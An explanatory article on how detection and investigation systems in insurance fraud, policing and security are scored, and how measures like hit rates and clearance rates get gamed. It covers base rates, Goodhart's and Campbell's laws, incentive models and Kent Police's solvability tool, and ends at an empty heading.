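# Metric gaming in automated detection and investigation systems

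## How detection and investigation systems work and how they are scored

Metric gaming means raising a performance measure by methods that do not serve the purpose behind it. In fraud control, policing and computer security, the measure is usually a count or a percentage, such as the number of flagged claims that turned out to be fraudulent, the number of recorded crimes the police solved, or the amount of money an agency saved. Much of the work behind these figures starts with a detection system, software that scans records, signals or code and flags possible fraud, crime, attacks or errors. People then decide which flagged items to investigate and how each investigation ends. Those who pay for the work seldom observe it directly, and they use the figures to renew contracts and set budgets.

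Any number used to score these systems is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for a goal nobody can measure directly. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) gives policing as one example, where people want to know about crime, so they measure arrests. Whether a proxy rises and falls with its goal depends on how the count is produced.

### One claim, from signal to appeal

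In an imaginary motor claim in California, where written state rules set out most of the steps, a driver with a two-week-old policy reports a low-speed collision. Three passengers claim neck injuries, and all go to the same clinic.

These details are signals, which insurers call red flags. The California Code of Regulations' *Definitions* describes red flags as facts or events that support an inference of possible fraud, including patterns across claims and the claimant's history. Software finds some signals by comparing the claim with other records. For example, it may find that the clinic appears in forty earlier injury claims. Claims handlers find others by reading the file and talking to the driver. *Detecting Suspected Insurance Fraud*, in the same code, makes identifying red flags part of the handlers' regular duties and requires the insurer to give them a written list of red flags.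 The only number at this stage is the count of claims processed.

The software combines signals into a score and raises an alert when the score passes a chosen threshold. The alert goes to the insurer's Special Investigative Unit (SIU), which handles suspected fraud. On the California Department of Insurance's *SIU Annual Report* (2023) form, insurers enter how many claims they processed and how many suspected frauds they reported to the unit, the state and district attorneys. They must also describe the computer programs they use to look for patterns.

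The next step is triage, the decision to investigate an alert, defer it or drop it. Software can rank the queue, but the unit is responsible for investigating. The California Code of Regulations' *Investigating Suspected Insurance Fraud* requires it to investigate every credible referral, including automated ones, and a single red flag makes a referral credible. The only exception is when a preliminary review makes it reasonably clear that the red flags have an innocent explanation, such as the clinic being the only one in town. The unit then need not open a case, but it must record its reasons. Triage is scored by the share of alerts that become cases.

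The same rule sets a minimum for the investigation itself. Investigators must analyse the file, identify and interview possible witnesses, search industry databases and preserve the evidence. They then write a summary that states who misrepresented what, why it matters to the claim and whether the investigation is complete. Software's only remaining role at this stage is searching databases. The office records the dates it opened and closed the case.

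The unit closes the case with a label called a disposition, and the insurer pays, reduces or refuses the claim. An insurer that concludes fraud may be occurring has 60 days to report it to the state's Fraud Division, which, under the California Insurance Code, reviews each report and investigates further where it sees the need. The insurer can report before finishing its own investigation, as long as it has done as much as is reasonable and, under § 2698.37 of the California Code of Regulations, indicates whether more work remains. The insurer can therefore count a claim as a closed case while the state counts it as a new report.

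In fiscal year 2020-21, according to the California Department of Insurance, the state's Fraud Division received 23,846 reports of suspected fraud and opened 1,278 new cases, about one for every nineteen reports. In the same year it made 610 arrests, sent 803 cases to prosecutors and won 386 convictions. The department's *Automobile Fraud* shows a similar pattern for motor insurance alone a year later, with 12,643 reports and 512 new cases. Reports that did not lead to a new case may still have concerned fraud. Dividing 386 by 1,278 does not give a conviction rate, because many of the year's convictions must have come from cases that detectives opened earlier.

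Finally, the driver can dispute a refusal, and a defendant can win an acquittal. Software plays little part at this stage, when a reviewer or a judge looks at the evidence again. The overturn rate is the share of appealed or re-reviewed decisions that end in reversal. Reversals come late. If the insurer counted the claim as confirmed fraud in March and a court finds for the driver the following year, the March figure stays wrong until somebody corrects it. The overturn rate also excludes claimants who give up without appealing.

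### The basic measures

Suppose now that an insurer receives 1,000,000 claims in a year and that 1,000 of them are fraudulent. Its detection system flags 90% of the fraudulent claims and, by mistake, 1% of the honest ones. A confusion matrix sets what the system flagged against what was true:

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 (true positives, TP) | 9,990 (false positives, FP) | 10,890 |
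| Not flagged | 100 (false negatives, FN) | 989,010 (true negatives, TN) | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Four measures come straight out of the table.

| Measure | Formula | Here |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate (precision) | TP / (TP + FP) | 900 / 10,890 = 8.3% |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 900 / 1,000 = 90% |
| False-positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 9,990 / 999,000 = 1% |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all claims | 989,910 / 1,000,000 = 99.0% |

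In practice nobody can fill in the row of unflagged claims, because insurers learn the truth mainly about the claims they investigate, a problem statisticians call selective labels. Recall is therefore an estimate at best. An office can calculate its hit rate from its own closed files, which is probably one reason hit rates are so common in contracts and annual reports.

The other usual measures describe the investigation rather than the software. The clearance rate is the number of crimes that police count as solved, divided by the number they record. Police supply both figures, and neither depends on whether the solution was correct. Time to close is the time from opening a case to its disposition, usually averaged over closed cases, so a case that stays open for years does not affect the average until it closes.

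Money recovered is what the insurer paid out and got back. Money saved is what it would have paid if nobody had intervened, which has to be estimated. If the insurer refuses a $40,000 injury claim that it would otherwise have bargained down to $15,000, it has saved $15,000, though $40,000 is easier to record. Government programmes face the same choice between identified and adjusted savings. The $1.13 billion of "potential loss" in the Fraud Division's 2020-21 figures is neither money recovered nor money saved.

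The share of cases sent to prosecutors depends on which cases are counted in the total. The California Department of Insurance's *2023 Annual Report of the Insurance Commissioner* (2023) gives a total of 3,449 cases, of which detectives sent 859 to prosecutors. That is 25%, down from 63% in 2020-21, even though more cases reached prosecutors. The share probably fell because the earlier total counts newly assigned cases, while the later one appears to cover the whole caseload.

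### The base-rate problem

A system that catches nine frauds in ten and wrongly flags one honest claim in a hundred sounds excellent, yet eleven of every twelve alerts it produces are false. The cause is the base rate, the share of all claims that are fraudulent. Write *p* for the base rate, *R* for recall and *F* for the false-positive rate, and Bayes' theorem gives

hit rate = *pR* / (*pR* + (1 − *p*)*F*).

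When *p* is one in a thousand, there are 999 honest claims for each fraudulent one, so even a false-positive rate *F* of 1% produces many more false alerts than true ones. Better recall hardly helps, because the hit rate would rise only to 9.1% even if the system caught every fraud. For half the alerts to be true, *F* would have to fall to about 0.09%.

Accuracy is misleading here. A system that flags nothing is right about all 999,000 honest claims and wrong about all 1,000 fraudulent ones, so it is 99.9% accurate. The working system is 99.0% accurate, so an insurer that compared them on accuracy alone would choose the one that catches no fraud.

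In 2000 Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that looks for break-ins to computer networks. The article assumes a small installation that produces 1,000,000 audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. Only 20 records in a million then matter. Even a perfect detector with a false alarm rate of one in 100,000 would be right in 66% of its alarms, and with a more realistic recall of 70% the figure drops to about 58%. If the system raised 100 false alarms a day, about 2% of alarms would be real. (What Axelsson calls the "detection rate" is recall. In British police statistics the same phrase means the clearance rate.)

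The same arithmetic applies to detecting any rare event. Axelsson also claims that a security officer who sees mostly false alarms will soon ignore all alarms, but the evidence for this is weaker. No one had run experiments on intrusion detection at the time, so Axelsson relied on studies of operators in power stations, mills and ships. These suggested that most people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

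Low hit rates make triage unavoidable. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, a later paper on the same problem, treats responding to every signal as too costly and ignoring signals as making the system pointless. An insurer with 10,890 alerts and staff for 1,000 investigations would find about 83 frauds if it chose alerts at random. In practice it will use some other method of choosing, which will affect every number it later reports.

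### Who uses the numbers

The operator, here the insurer's investigative unit, uses hit rates and closing times to set the alert threshold and decide how many investigators to hire. The software vendor uses hit rates to tune the product and argue for renewing the contract. A high hit rate suits both, and neither has an immediate reason to look for the frauds the system missed.

Funders decide how much money detection and investigation get. Under the California Insurance Code's *Section 1872.86* (2023), each insurer pays the state up to $5,100 a year to support the Fraud Division, which must publish how many referrals it received and how many investigations it opened. The state also funds local prosecutors. The California Department of Insurance's *2022 Annual Report of the Insurance Commissioner* (2022) lists $78.5 million in awards to them, followed directly by 2,796 prosecuted cases and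 818 convictions. A reader could easily take the convictions as the return on the money. If funders did too, prosecutors would have a reason to prefer easy convictions, though this is not evidence that any prosecutor has done so.

Auditors decide whether to trust the figures and whether the operator is doing its job. The California Department of Insurance examines insurers' special investigative units (SIUs), and its *SIU Training Compliance* covers staffing, training, detection, investigation and referral. These topics mostly concern how the unit works, so an insurer could pass or fail regardless of its hit rate.

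### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

In the 1970s, two social scientists described what happens to a number once people start to act on it. One was Charles Goodhart, an economist writing about money. Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, examined the troubles that followed when Britain adopted a new approach to monetary control in 1971. Thomas and Uminsky recount that central banks in several countries had targeted monetary quantities with a stable relationship to inflation, and that in most cases the relationship then broke down. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, quote the original wording, which says that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse" once it is used for control. They also distinguish several mechanisms that are now called Goodhart's law. The popular version, that a measure which becomes a target "ceases to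 be a good measure", is a later paraphrase.

In a 1976 essay on evaluating social programmes, Campbell (2011) argued that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator for its decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the indicator, and the more the indicator will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". This claim, known as Campbell's law, goes further than Goodhart's point that the number stops being informative, because Campbell argued that the work itself also gets worse.

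One of Campbell's examples was the police clearance rate. Departments under pressure to raise it could leave complaints unrecorded, or record them only after solving the crime. Campbell also cites the sociologist Jerome Skolnick's finding that a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, some of which Skolnick believed the burglar had not committed. False confessions raised the clearance rate while the real burglars stayed free. Campbell took this evidence seriously but called it "predominantly anecdotal". It is stronger evidence that these practices occur than of how often they occur.

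### Error, prioritisation, distorted optimisation and gaming

Suppose the insurer's hit rate climbs from 8% to 30% in a year. The increase could have at least four quite different causes, and the figure alone is not enough to determine which ones were responsible.

The number may be wrong because of an honest error. For example, a clerk may enter the same confirmed frauds twice, or a software update may drop some of the false alerts from the log. In 1969, Campbell distinguished "chaotic error and systematic bias" in public records from politically motivated changes to them, in a passage quoted in *Getting the Crime Rate Down*, a study of crime statistics in the District of Columbia.

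Or the unit may have become better at choosing which alerts to investigate. With staff for 1,000 investigations, it sensibly starts with the alerts that have the strongest evidence and the largest sums at stake, and the same staff stop more fraud than before. A rough way to tell this from gaming is to ask whether the unit would make the same choices if nobody counted hits.

Distorted optimisation means pursuing a measure, deliberately or not, in a way that raises it but harms the goal. Fraud investigators, for example, might drift towards small, clumsy frauds that are easy to prove and leave an organised ring of clinics uninvestigated. Campbell cites an employment office that rated its staff by how many people they placed in jobs. The staff concentrated on the easiest clients and neglected those who most needed the service, though they may well have thought they were doing a good job.

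Gaming also requires that the actor knows, or should know, that the method does not serve the goal. Campbell's clearest case is a teaching experiment in Texarkana, where contractors' pay depended on how much pupils' test scores rose. The contractors taught the answers to specific items on the final test. They argued that they had fulfilled the contract because the agreed goal was better scores on that one test. Most observers thought it scandalous, and Campbell agreed that scores lose their value once they become the aim of teaching.

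The defence still deserves some attention, because anyone who works to a badly written target can use it. The evidence against the contractors was their conduct, which an outside evaluator uncovered and could not have established from the scores alone. For the insurer, the equivalent evidence would be an instruction to drop hard cases before the reporting date, or a change to the definition of a hit by someone who knew how it would affect the figure. Without such evidence, a rise from 8% to 30% is a reason to look at the files, but an accusation of gaming would be premature.

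## Why maximising one measure can defeat its purpose

An insurer might notice that its best investigators have high hit rates, start paying all its investigators for high hit rates, and find a year later that it catches less fraud. This can happen even if no one is dishonest. Manheim and Garrabrant divide the mechanisms behind Goodhart's law into four "Goodhart effects", which often occur together, and they expect the problems to get worse the more strongly anyone optimises for the proxy.

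### The four Goodhart effects

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise in the measure. Suppose an insurer tries twenty fraud-detection products on the same 200 old alerts and buys the one with the highest hit rate. The winner is probably a good product, but it probably also suited those 200 alerts by luck, so its hit rate will drop on new alerts. Manheim and Garrabrant model the measure as the goal plus random noise, so choosing a high total means choosing high values of both. If quality and luck followed bell curves of the same width, about half of the winner's lead over the average product would be luck.

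They consider this effect unavoidable because no proxy is exact. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they act in, describes it as the easiest kind to overcome, because Bayes' theorem shows how far to discount a high score. Both views can be right, since the insurer cannot remove luck from the trial results but can expect a lower hit rate than the trial gave. The product that scored highest is still the best one to buy.

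Extremal Goodhart happens when selection reaches cases unlike those used to check the measure. A bank finds that, among accounts making up to thirty card payments a day, those making more payments are more likely to be used by thieves. It then investigates the accounts with the most payments, but these belong to a bus company and a parking operator, and the hit rate falls sharply. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish cases where the model is too simple, such as a straight line drawn through a curve, from cases like this one, where the relationship itself is different at the extreme. More data on ordinary accounts would not have revealed the problem, which is why *Embedded Agency* rates extremal Goodhart as harder to anticipate.

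Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes a measure without changing what links it to the goal. In a security team, for example, the analysts who close alerts fastest may also miss the fewest attacks, because experienced people do both well. If the manager orders everyone to close alerts within ten minutes, closing times fall, but nobody becomes more experienced, and attacks that need an hour's work go unnoticed. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that a moderate intervention of this sort can do better than an extreme one.

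Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims. For example, a software company offers its programmers $500 for each security flaw they find in its code, and some of them add flaws so they can find them and collect the reward. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a story that people in colonial India supposedly bred cobras to collect a British reward for dead ones. In the other version, the second party already had its own aims and exploits a measure that somebody else chose. A fraud ring might learn that an insurer looks closely at injury claims above $10,000 and submit claims for $9,800.

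Detection work has two kinds of adversary, fraudsters who want to escape notice and vendors and operators who want good figures. Thomas and Uminsky describe three forms of gaming under Soviet production targets, citing Bevan and Hood, who studied targets in England's health service. Managers held back output to keep next year's target from rising, their results clustered around the target, and they met it by neglecting important work that nobody measured. Economists have a precise model of this neglect, which applies even to people who have no wish to cheat.

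### Counted and uncounted work

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) argue that many employers pay a fixed wage, even when they have a good measure of output, because incentive pay affects what people work on as well as how hard they work. Teachers who earn more for higher test scores may focus more on the tested skills and spend less time on curiosity and writing.

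A small version of the model shows how this could happen in a fraud unit. An investigator puts effort *e*₁ into work that the insurer counts, such as closing simple cases of proven fraud, and effort *e*₂ into work that it does not count, such as tracing the links between clinics. The cost of this effort to the investigator is

cost = (*e*₁² + *e*₂²)/2 + *g*·*e*₁·*e*₂.

The squares mean that each extra hour is more tiring than the one before. The number *g* is the degree to which one kind of work makes the other harder. It is positive when the two compete for the same time and attention. The investigator also gets satisfaction *m* from each unit of either kind of work, and a bonus *b* for each unit of counted work, and so chooses *e*₁ and *e*₂ to maximise

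(*m* + *b*)·*e*₁ + *m*·*e*₂ − cost.

The investigator adds each kind of work until the last unit brings in exactly what it costs:

*m* + *b* = *e*₁ + *g*·*e*₂ 

*m* = *e*₂ + *g*·*e*₁.

Solving the two equations gives

*e*₁ = *m*/(1 + *g*) + *b*/(1 − *g*²) 

*e*₂ = *m*/(1 + *g*) − *g*·*b*/(1 − *g*²).

The bonus appears in both lines, although the insurer pays it only for counted work. When *g* is positive, every increase in the bonus reduces uncounted work, as the minus sign in the second line shows. Suppose *m* = 1, *g* = 0.5, and tracing clinics is worth three times as much to the insurer as closing simple cases, so the true value of the work is *e*₁ + 3*e*₂.

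| Bonus *b* | Counted work *e*₁ | Uncounted work *e*₂ | True value *e*₁ + 3*e*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 2.33 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |

The amount of counted work triples, but the total value of all the work falls by a quarter. An insurer that looked only at closed cases would conclude that the bonus was a great success.

If a unit of uncounted work is worth *v* units of counted work, a bonus lowers the total only when *v* × *g* is greater than 1. In this example the product is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. If the two kinds of work competed less, with *g* at 0.2, the same bonus would raise the total. The total stops falling when *b* reaches 1, because the investigator then has no uncounted work left to give up. A bonus of about 1.67 would bring the total back to 2.67, but the investigator would be putting four times the original effort into simple cases and none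 into the clinics.

When *g* is below zero, the two kinds of work are complements, meaning each makes the other easier. Interviewing passengers in small cases, for example, might teach an investigator how a ring of clinics recruits its patients. With *g* = −0.5, raising the bonus from 0 to 1 increases counted work from 2 to 3.33, uncounted work from 2 to 2.67, and total value from 8 to 11.33. An insurer should therefore find out whether one kind of work helps or hinders the rest before paying a bonus for it.

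The argument also depends on *m*. If investigators got no satisfaction from the job, they would do no uncounted work for a bonus to displace. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that single-task models usually assume nobody works without incentive pay, and that this assumption is harmless with one task but matters a great deal with several. The case against bonuses is therefore strongest where staff already care about uncounted work.

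Ignoring noise, their formula puts the best bonus for this investigator at 1 − 3 × 0.5 = −0.5, so the insurer should charge the investigator for every unit of counted work. That would not work in practice, because the investigator could leave cases off the count. When people can freely lower their own figures, the best available bonus is zero, even if the count is perfectly accurate.

Holmstrom and Milgrom reach a more extreme result for jobs that are worthless without the unmeasured part. In their example, a contractor remodels a house, and the owner can measure how late the work is but not how carefully it is done. If the contractor can switch any hour freely between working faster and working more carefully (*g* = 1), even a tiny bonus for punctuality draws all the effort away from care, so a fixed wage is best. Fraud investigation is somewhat like this, since a quickly closed case is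 worth little if the accusation is false.

Their evidence concerns how companies arrange pay and jobs. Anderson and Schmittlein found that electronics companies tended to employ their own sales staff, rather than independent agents, where individual sales were hard to measure. This fits the model and suggests that employers behave as if these distortions were expensive. The finding does not measure how much uncounted work a bonus would displace in a fraud unit.

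### Distortion and noise

An insurer usually has to choose among several imperfect measures, and it helps to know which faults matter most. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes performance measures by two properties. Distortion is a mismatch between the actions that raise the measure and the actions that serve the goal. Risk comes from noise, the ups and downs that the person being measured cannot control. (Distortion in this sense is a property of a measure. Distorted optimisation is what people do with one.)

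Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, explains the idea with geometry. Draw an arrow for the goal, pointing one unit along the axis for simple cases and three units along the axis for tracing clinics. A measure that counts only simple cases is an arrow lying flat along the first axis, 72 degrees away from the goal. A measure that gives equal credit to both kinds of work is only 27 degrees away. In Gibbons's model the best bonus is

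(length of goal arrow / length of measure arrow) × cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the arrows. The ratio of lengths corrects for the units. The cosine makes the bonus smaller as the measure points further from the goal, until at 90 degrees the best bonus is zero.

In the same model, the gain from using a measure, after subtracting the cost of effort, is proportional to the square of the cosine. Counting only simple cases therefore yields 10% of the gain from a perfectly aligned measure. Equal credit yields 80%, even though it still gives too little weight to tracing clinics. Gibbons and Kaplan (2015), in *Formal Measures in Informal Management*, use the formula to show why an employer might pay for a new measure with a smaller angle. However, the model leaves out competition between tasks, so a badly aligned bonus wastes effort in it without reducing the uncounted work. The uncounted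 work falls only if *g* is positive, as in the earlier example.

Noise is easier to deal with than distortion because it evens out over a longer period or a larger team. A run of clumsy fraudsters, for example, may raise one investigator's count for a few months. But if the count never includes tracing clinics, even ten years of counting will not correct the distortion.

A measure that has closely tracked a goal in the past can still distort behaviour when people are rewarded for raising it. Gibbons, drawing on Baker's work, gives the example of a division's earnings and its company's share price. The two may correlate closely because both rise and fall with the economy, but a manager who earns a bonus on this year's earnings has reason to neglect the long-term decisions that also affect the share price. Similarly, confirmed frauds and money saved will both go up in a year when more people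 commit fraud. If a vendor showed an insurer a chart of the two moving together, the insurer could not tell from it whether paying for confirmed frauds would send investigators to the right cases.

An example in Gibbons comes close to detection work. Sears, the American retailer, paid mechanics in its car-repair shops according to the profit on repairs that customers authorised. Mechanics misled customers into authorising unnecessary repairs, California officials prepared to close the shops across the state, and Sears abolished the scheme in 1992. The company presumably knew its repair profits quite accurately, and a more precise count would not have helped, because an unnecessary repair added to profit just as a necessary one did.

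### Rare but very large errors

Selecting for high scores can also do harm when nobody changes their behaviour, if the measure contains a few enormous errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the measure as *M* = *G* + *ξ*, where *G* is the goal and *ξ* is the gap between them, and examine how selecting ever higher values of *M* affects *G*. The effect depends on the tail of the gap, meaning how often it takes extreme values. Errors ten times the usual size practically never occur in a normal distribution, but in a heavy-tailed one, such as a power law, they can occur often enough to fill the top of a list ranked by *M*.

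Suppose an insurer has 10,000 alerts whose true losses are spread evenly between $0 and $10,000, and it investigates those with the highest estimated loss. In one version, every estimate is wrong by $1,000, half of them too high and half too low. In the other, 9,900 estimates are exactly right, 50 are $10,000 too high and 50 are $10,000 too low, perhaps because of typing mistakes. The two versions have the same error variance and the same correlation, 0.94, between estimated and true losses.

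| Alerts investigated | Average true loss, many small errors | Average true loss, few large errors |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Top 1,000 | $9,000 | $9,300 |
| Top 100 | $9,900 | $7,500 |
| Top 50 | $9,950 | $5,000 |

With few large errors, the 50 inflated estimates outrank all the correct ones. An insurer that investigates only the top 50 does no better than if it had drawn alerts at random, even though their average *estimated* loss is $15,000. (Because these errors are all the same size, choosing fewer than 50 would start to help again. Under a true power law there would be still larger errors at the top.)

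El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove more general versions of this. When both the goal and the gap follow normal distributions, the correlation among the top scores fades to zero, but extremely slowly, and the goal keeps improving. When the goal has an upper limit and the gap follows an exponential distribution, which has a somewhat heavier tail, the goal improves and then levels off, after which further selection has no effect on it. With a power-law gap, the goal improves at first and then falls back towards its average without selection.

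When errors follow a power law, the correlation between score and value can even turn negative among the top-scoring cases. A low-value case needs a larger error than a high-value case to clear a high threshold. Power-law errors that exceed a given size tend to exceed it by an amount proportional to that size, so the low-value cases that clear the threshold tend to have higher scores than the high-value ones.

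Selecting the highest estimates works very well when true losses have a heavier tail than the errors, because an enormous estimate then probably reflects an enormous fraud. Some insurance data may well fit this pattern, since a few frauds are very large. Even when the errors had the heavier tail, results on the goal began to worsen in one worked example only among roughly the top one in four million options.

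El-Mhamdi and Hoang also offer a rule of thumb for heavy-tailed gaps. If the measure and the goal have correlation *ρ*, selecting a smaller share of the options than √(1/*ρ*² − 1) can be counterproductive. A correlation of 0.9 would allow selecting no fewer than the top 49%, and 0.99 no fewer than the top 14%. Selecting the top 1%, roughly the share of claims the motor insurer flagged in the earlier example, would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is crude, since it gives a limit of about 35% for the 10,000 alerts above, yet investigating the top 10% worked very well. It is more useful as a warning that a correlation that sounds high may give no protection when only a small share is selected.

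One simulation illustrates how far maximising a measure can fall short of the goal. Researchers generated 100,000 versions of a simple recommendation algorithm and scored them with a measure that underestimated how much past recommendations shape a user's tastes. Although the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal, the version that scored highest on the measure scored 986 on the goal, compared with 56,539 for the best version. The researchers say this is not compelling evidence about real systems.

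Most of these theorems assume that the gap is independent of the goal, which is doubtful for fraud. An organised ring can afford convincing paperwork, so estimates may be too low where the losses are largest. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that without independence, the harm can be unlimited if the worst options also have the most extreme errors. A sequel, *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025), drops the independence assumption. With normal distributions, the goal keeps rising as long as it varies more than the gap does, even though its correlation with the measure fades. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this "benign".

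They also construct a heavy-tailed example in which large errors occur where the goal is low, so pushing the measure up drives the goal down to its minimum. Surprisingly, the goal falls faster when the errors have a lighter tail, because a lighter tail in this example pairs each large error with an even lower value of the goal. An insurer would therefore need to know which cases have large errors as well as how common such errors are. Both papers are mathematical, and Majka and El-Mhamdi say that researchers still need to find out how common heavy tails are in practice.

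### When a single measure is safe

Paying by a single number sometimes works well. Gibbons mentions the economist Edward Lazear's finding that output rose after a company switched its windscreen fitters from salaries to payment per windscreen. The job is easy to monitor, fitters have little other important work, and they cannot easily add to the count without fitting a windscreen.

The models suggest a few conditions for this kind of success. The measure should cover the work that matters, or doing more of the counted work should make the uncounted work easier. Those being measured should be unable to change the number without doing the work. The selected cases should resemble those used to check the measure, and the measure's largest errors should be small compared with the real differences between cases. This last condition matters less when selection is mild.

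A hit rate in fraud detection does badly on the first two. It leaves out missed frauds, and looking for those uses the same investigators' time, so *g* is probably positive. Recall would cover them, but insurers can only estimate it. The investigative unit also chooses which cases to open and records how they ended, so it has a good deal of control over its own score, as police do over their clearance rates.

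The other conditions are harder to judge. Triage picks out unusual claims on purpose, and fraudsters change their methods, so this year's top alerts may not look much like last year's. An insurer would have to find out from its own data whether the errors have heavy tails. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that developers of general-purpose AI cannot know in advance at what point further optimisation becomes harmful, and that the conditions for a mild outcome are narrow. They conclude that developers must limit optimisation on principle, partly on the grounds that losing control of such a system would be irreversible. An insurer is in an easier position because it can raise a target gradually, investigate a random sample of the claims it would otherwise have paid, and lower the target again if the sample turns up more fraud than before.

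Some detection tasks come close to meeting all the conditions. One example is searching a company's accounts with software for invoices paid twice. Staff can check each match in a few minutes, and a full comparison of the accounts will reveal most of what the software missed. Money recovered is a reasonable single measure here, at least if the people who earn a bonus for recovering it are not the ones who pay the invoices.

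## Selecting the cases that will score well

An investigative unit can raise its hit rate without solving more cases by dropping the ones it expects to fail. Most units have to drop some cases anyway, so it is hard to tell sensible triage from selection meant to improve the figures. Police work on minor crime is a useful example because one English force has published the formula it uses to choose cases.

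### Solvability factors

In police research, a solvability factor is information that helps predict whether police will solve a crime. Olphin, Bandyopadhyay and Banerjee (2019), in *Solving burglary offences*, trace the idea to a 1967 study of 1,905 crimes. Police solved 86% of the crimes in which the victim named a suspect, and 12% of the others. In the 1970s the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, found that detectives contributed little to most solved cases. In about 22% of those cases officers made an arrest at the scene, and in about 44% the police already had the offender's identity when they took the report.

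In 1983 the criminologist John Eck proposed that cases fall into three groups, an idea later called the triage hypothesis. Some cases can be solved with almost no effort, some can't be solved with any reasonable amount of effort, and the rest have leads that need detective work. Eck's data on burglary and robbery supported this, since both the early evidence and the detectives' later work helped to predict arrests. Olphin and colleagues doubt that the groups are so distinct but think the hypothesis fits most of the evidence.

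Screening formulas can look more accurate than they are. One that Eck tested in 1979 correctly predicted the outcome of 85% of burglaries and wrongly closed 6% of them. Some forces solve only about 11% of their burglaries, so a formula that wrongly closed 6% of all their cases would close more than half of the solvable ones. *Solving burglary offences* tried to improve on this with 9,655 burglaries and 31 solvability factors, and its model would have cut the investigative workload by up to 42%.

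### Kent's Evidence-Based Investigative Tool

Kent Police, a large force in south-east England, began using a solvability score across the county in January 2018. *The Evidence-Based Investigative Tool (EBIT)* (McFadzien, Pughsley and colleagues, 2020) describes the version for minor assaults and public order offences, which excludes domestic abuse, hate crime and more serious assaults. The force chose these offences because they are numerous and hard to solve, and do relatively little harm. The number recorded had doubled over five years, partly because recording rules changed, while the number of charges and cautions stayed almost the same.

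The researchers randomly sampled 482 of the 2,804 solved cases and 522 of the 21,210 unsolved cases in Kent's 2016 records. (The paper's abstract swaps the two sample sizes.) A case counted as solved if it ended in a charge, a caution, a penalty notice or a community resolution, which is an agreement with the offender that avoids court. Experienced detectives read files and noted only what the police had known at the end of the preliminary investigation.

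A logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a number between 0 and 1, then picked out eight useful factors.

| Factor | Weight | Effect on the odds of a solution |
|---|---|---|
| Named suspect | 3.464 | × 32 |
| Victim supports prosecution | 2.387 | × 11 |
| Forensic evidence | 1.904 | × 6.7 |
| Report within 28 days | 1.606 | × 5.0 |
| Evidence from police officers | 1.413 | × 4.1 |
| Useful CCTV footage | 0.676 | × 2.0 |
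| Link to other cases | 0.629 | × 1.9 |
| Cooperative witness | 0.380 | × 1.5 |

To score a case, add the weights of all the factors present to a starting value of −6.758. Call the total *z*. Then

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

Whether the victim had been drinking and who reported the crime also helped to predict the outcome. The researchers left both out because they thought it unacceptable to treat drunk victims differently or to favour some informants over others.

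Staff in the control room answer the eight questions, and the software recommends an investigation if the score reaches 0.5. If the score is lower, they answer a set of public-interest questions, such as whether the victim has suffered repeated crimes, whether the suspect held a position of trust, and whether the suspect has a criminal record or is on bail. One worrying answer, or two for some questions, sends the case to a supervisor, who can order an investigation despite the low score. Staff never see the score, which makes it harder for them to adjust their answers to reach the threshold.

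### One assault through the equation

Suppose a man reports that a neighbour punched him outside a pub the night before. He names the neighbour and wants the police to prosecute, but there is no other evidence. His case scores

*z* = −6.758 + 1.606 + 3.464 + 2.387 = 0.699,

which gives 0.67, so the software recommends an investigation.

If he does not want a prosecution, *z* falls to −1.688 and the score to 0.16. CCTV footage and a cooperative witness would raise the score only to 0.35, and adding a link to another case would bring it to 0.499, just under the threshold. Forensic evidence alone would raise it to 0.55, above the threshold. If he did support a prosecution but waited five weeks to report the punch, his case would score 0.29.

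The tool's scores overstate the chance that a case will be solved, because almost half of the training cases were solved, compared with about 12% of the real caseload. After the usual statistical correction, a score of 0.67 means a chance of about 22%, not 67%, and the threshold of 0.5 means a chance of about 12.5%. The tool therefore selects roughly those cases with a better than average chance of being solved.

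Giving little weight to anything except a named suspect and a willing victim disadvantages people who were attacked by strangers or are afraid to support a prosecution. The man in the example may have to keep living next door to his attacker. Others may distrust the police or need a month to decide to come forward. The exclusions and the public-interest questions protect some of these people, particularly repeat victims, but a frightened first-time victim could easily be left unprotected. McFadzien and colleagues do not compare closure rates for different groups of victims, so nobody can tell from the study how large the disadvantage is.

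The weight on victim support may also reflect how hard the police tried. *Kent PEEL 2018*, a report by HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, found that Kent's officers were very likely to close a case if the victim was not fully engaged, sometimes without contacting the suspect. If officers did the same in 2016, some of the cases without victim support in the training data were unsolved because nobody pursued them, and the equation would have turned that existing practice into a rule.

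The answer about victim support can also be difficult to check. HMICFRS's *Overall summary* of its 2021/22 inspection found that most of the relevant files contained no auditable record of a victim's decision to withdraw. Its 2023–25 inspection found such a record in only 10 of 32 cases, though officers had considered proceeding without the victim in 21 of 23. These inspections covered crime in general, not EBIT cases specifically. In EBIT, changing the answer about victim support can by itself move a case's score from 0.16 to 0.67.

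### From 39% to 5%

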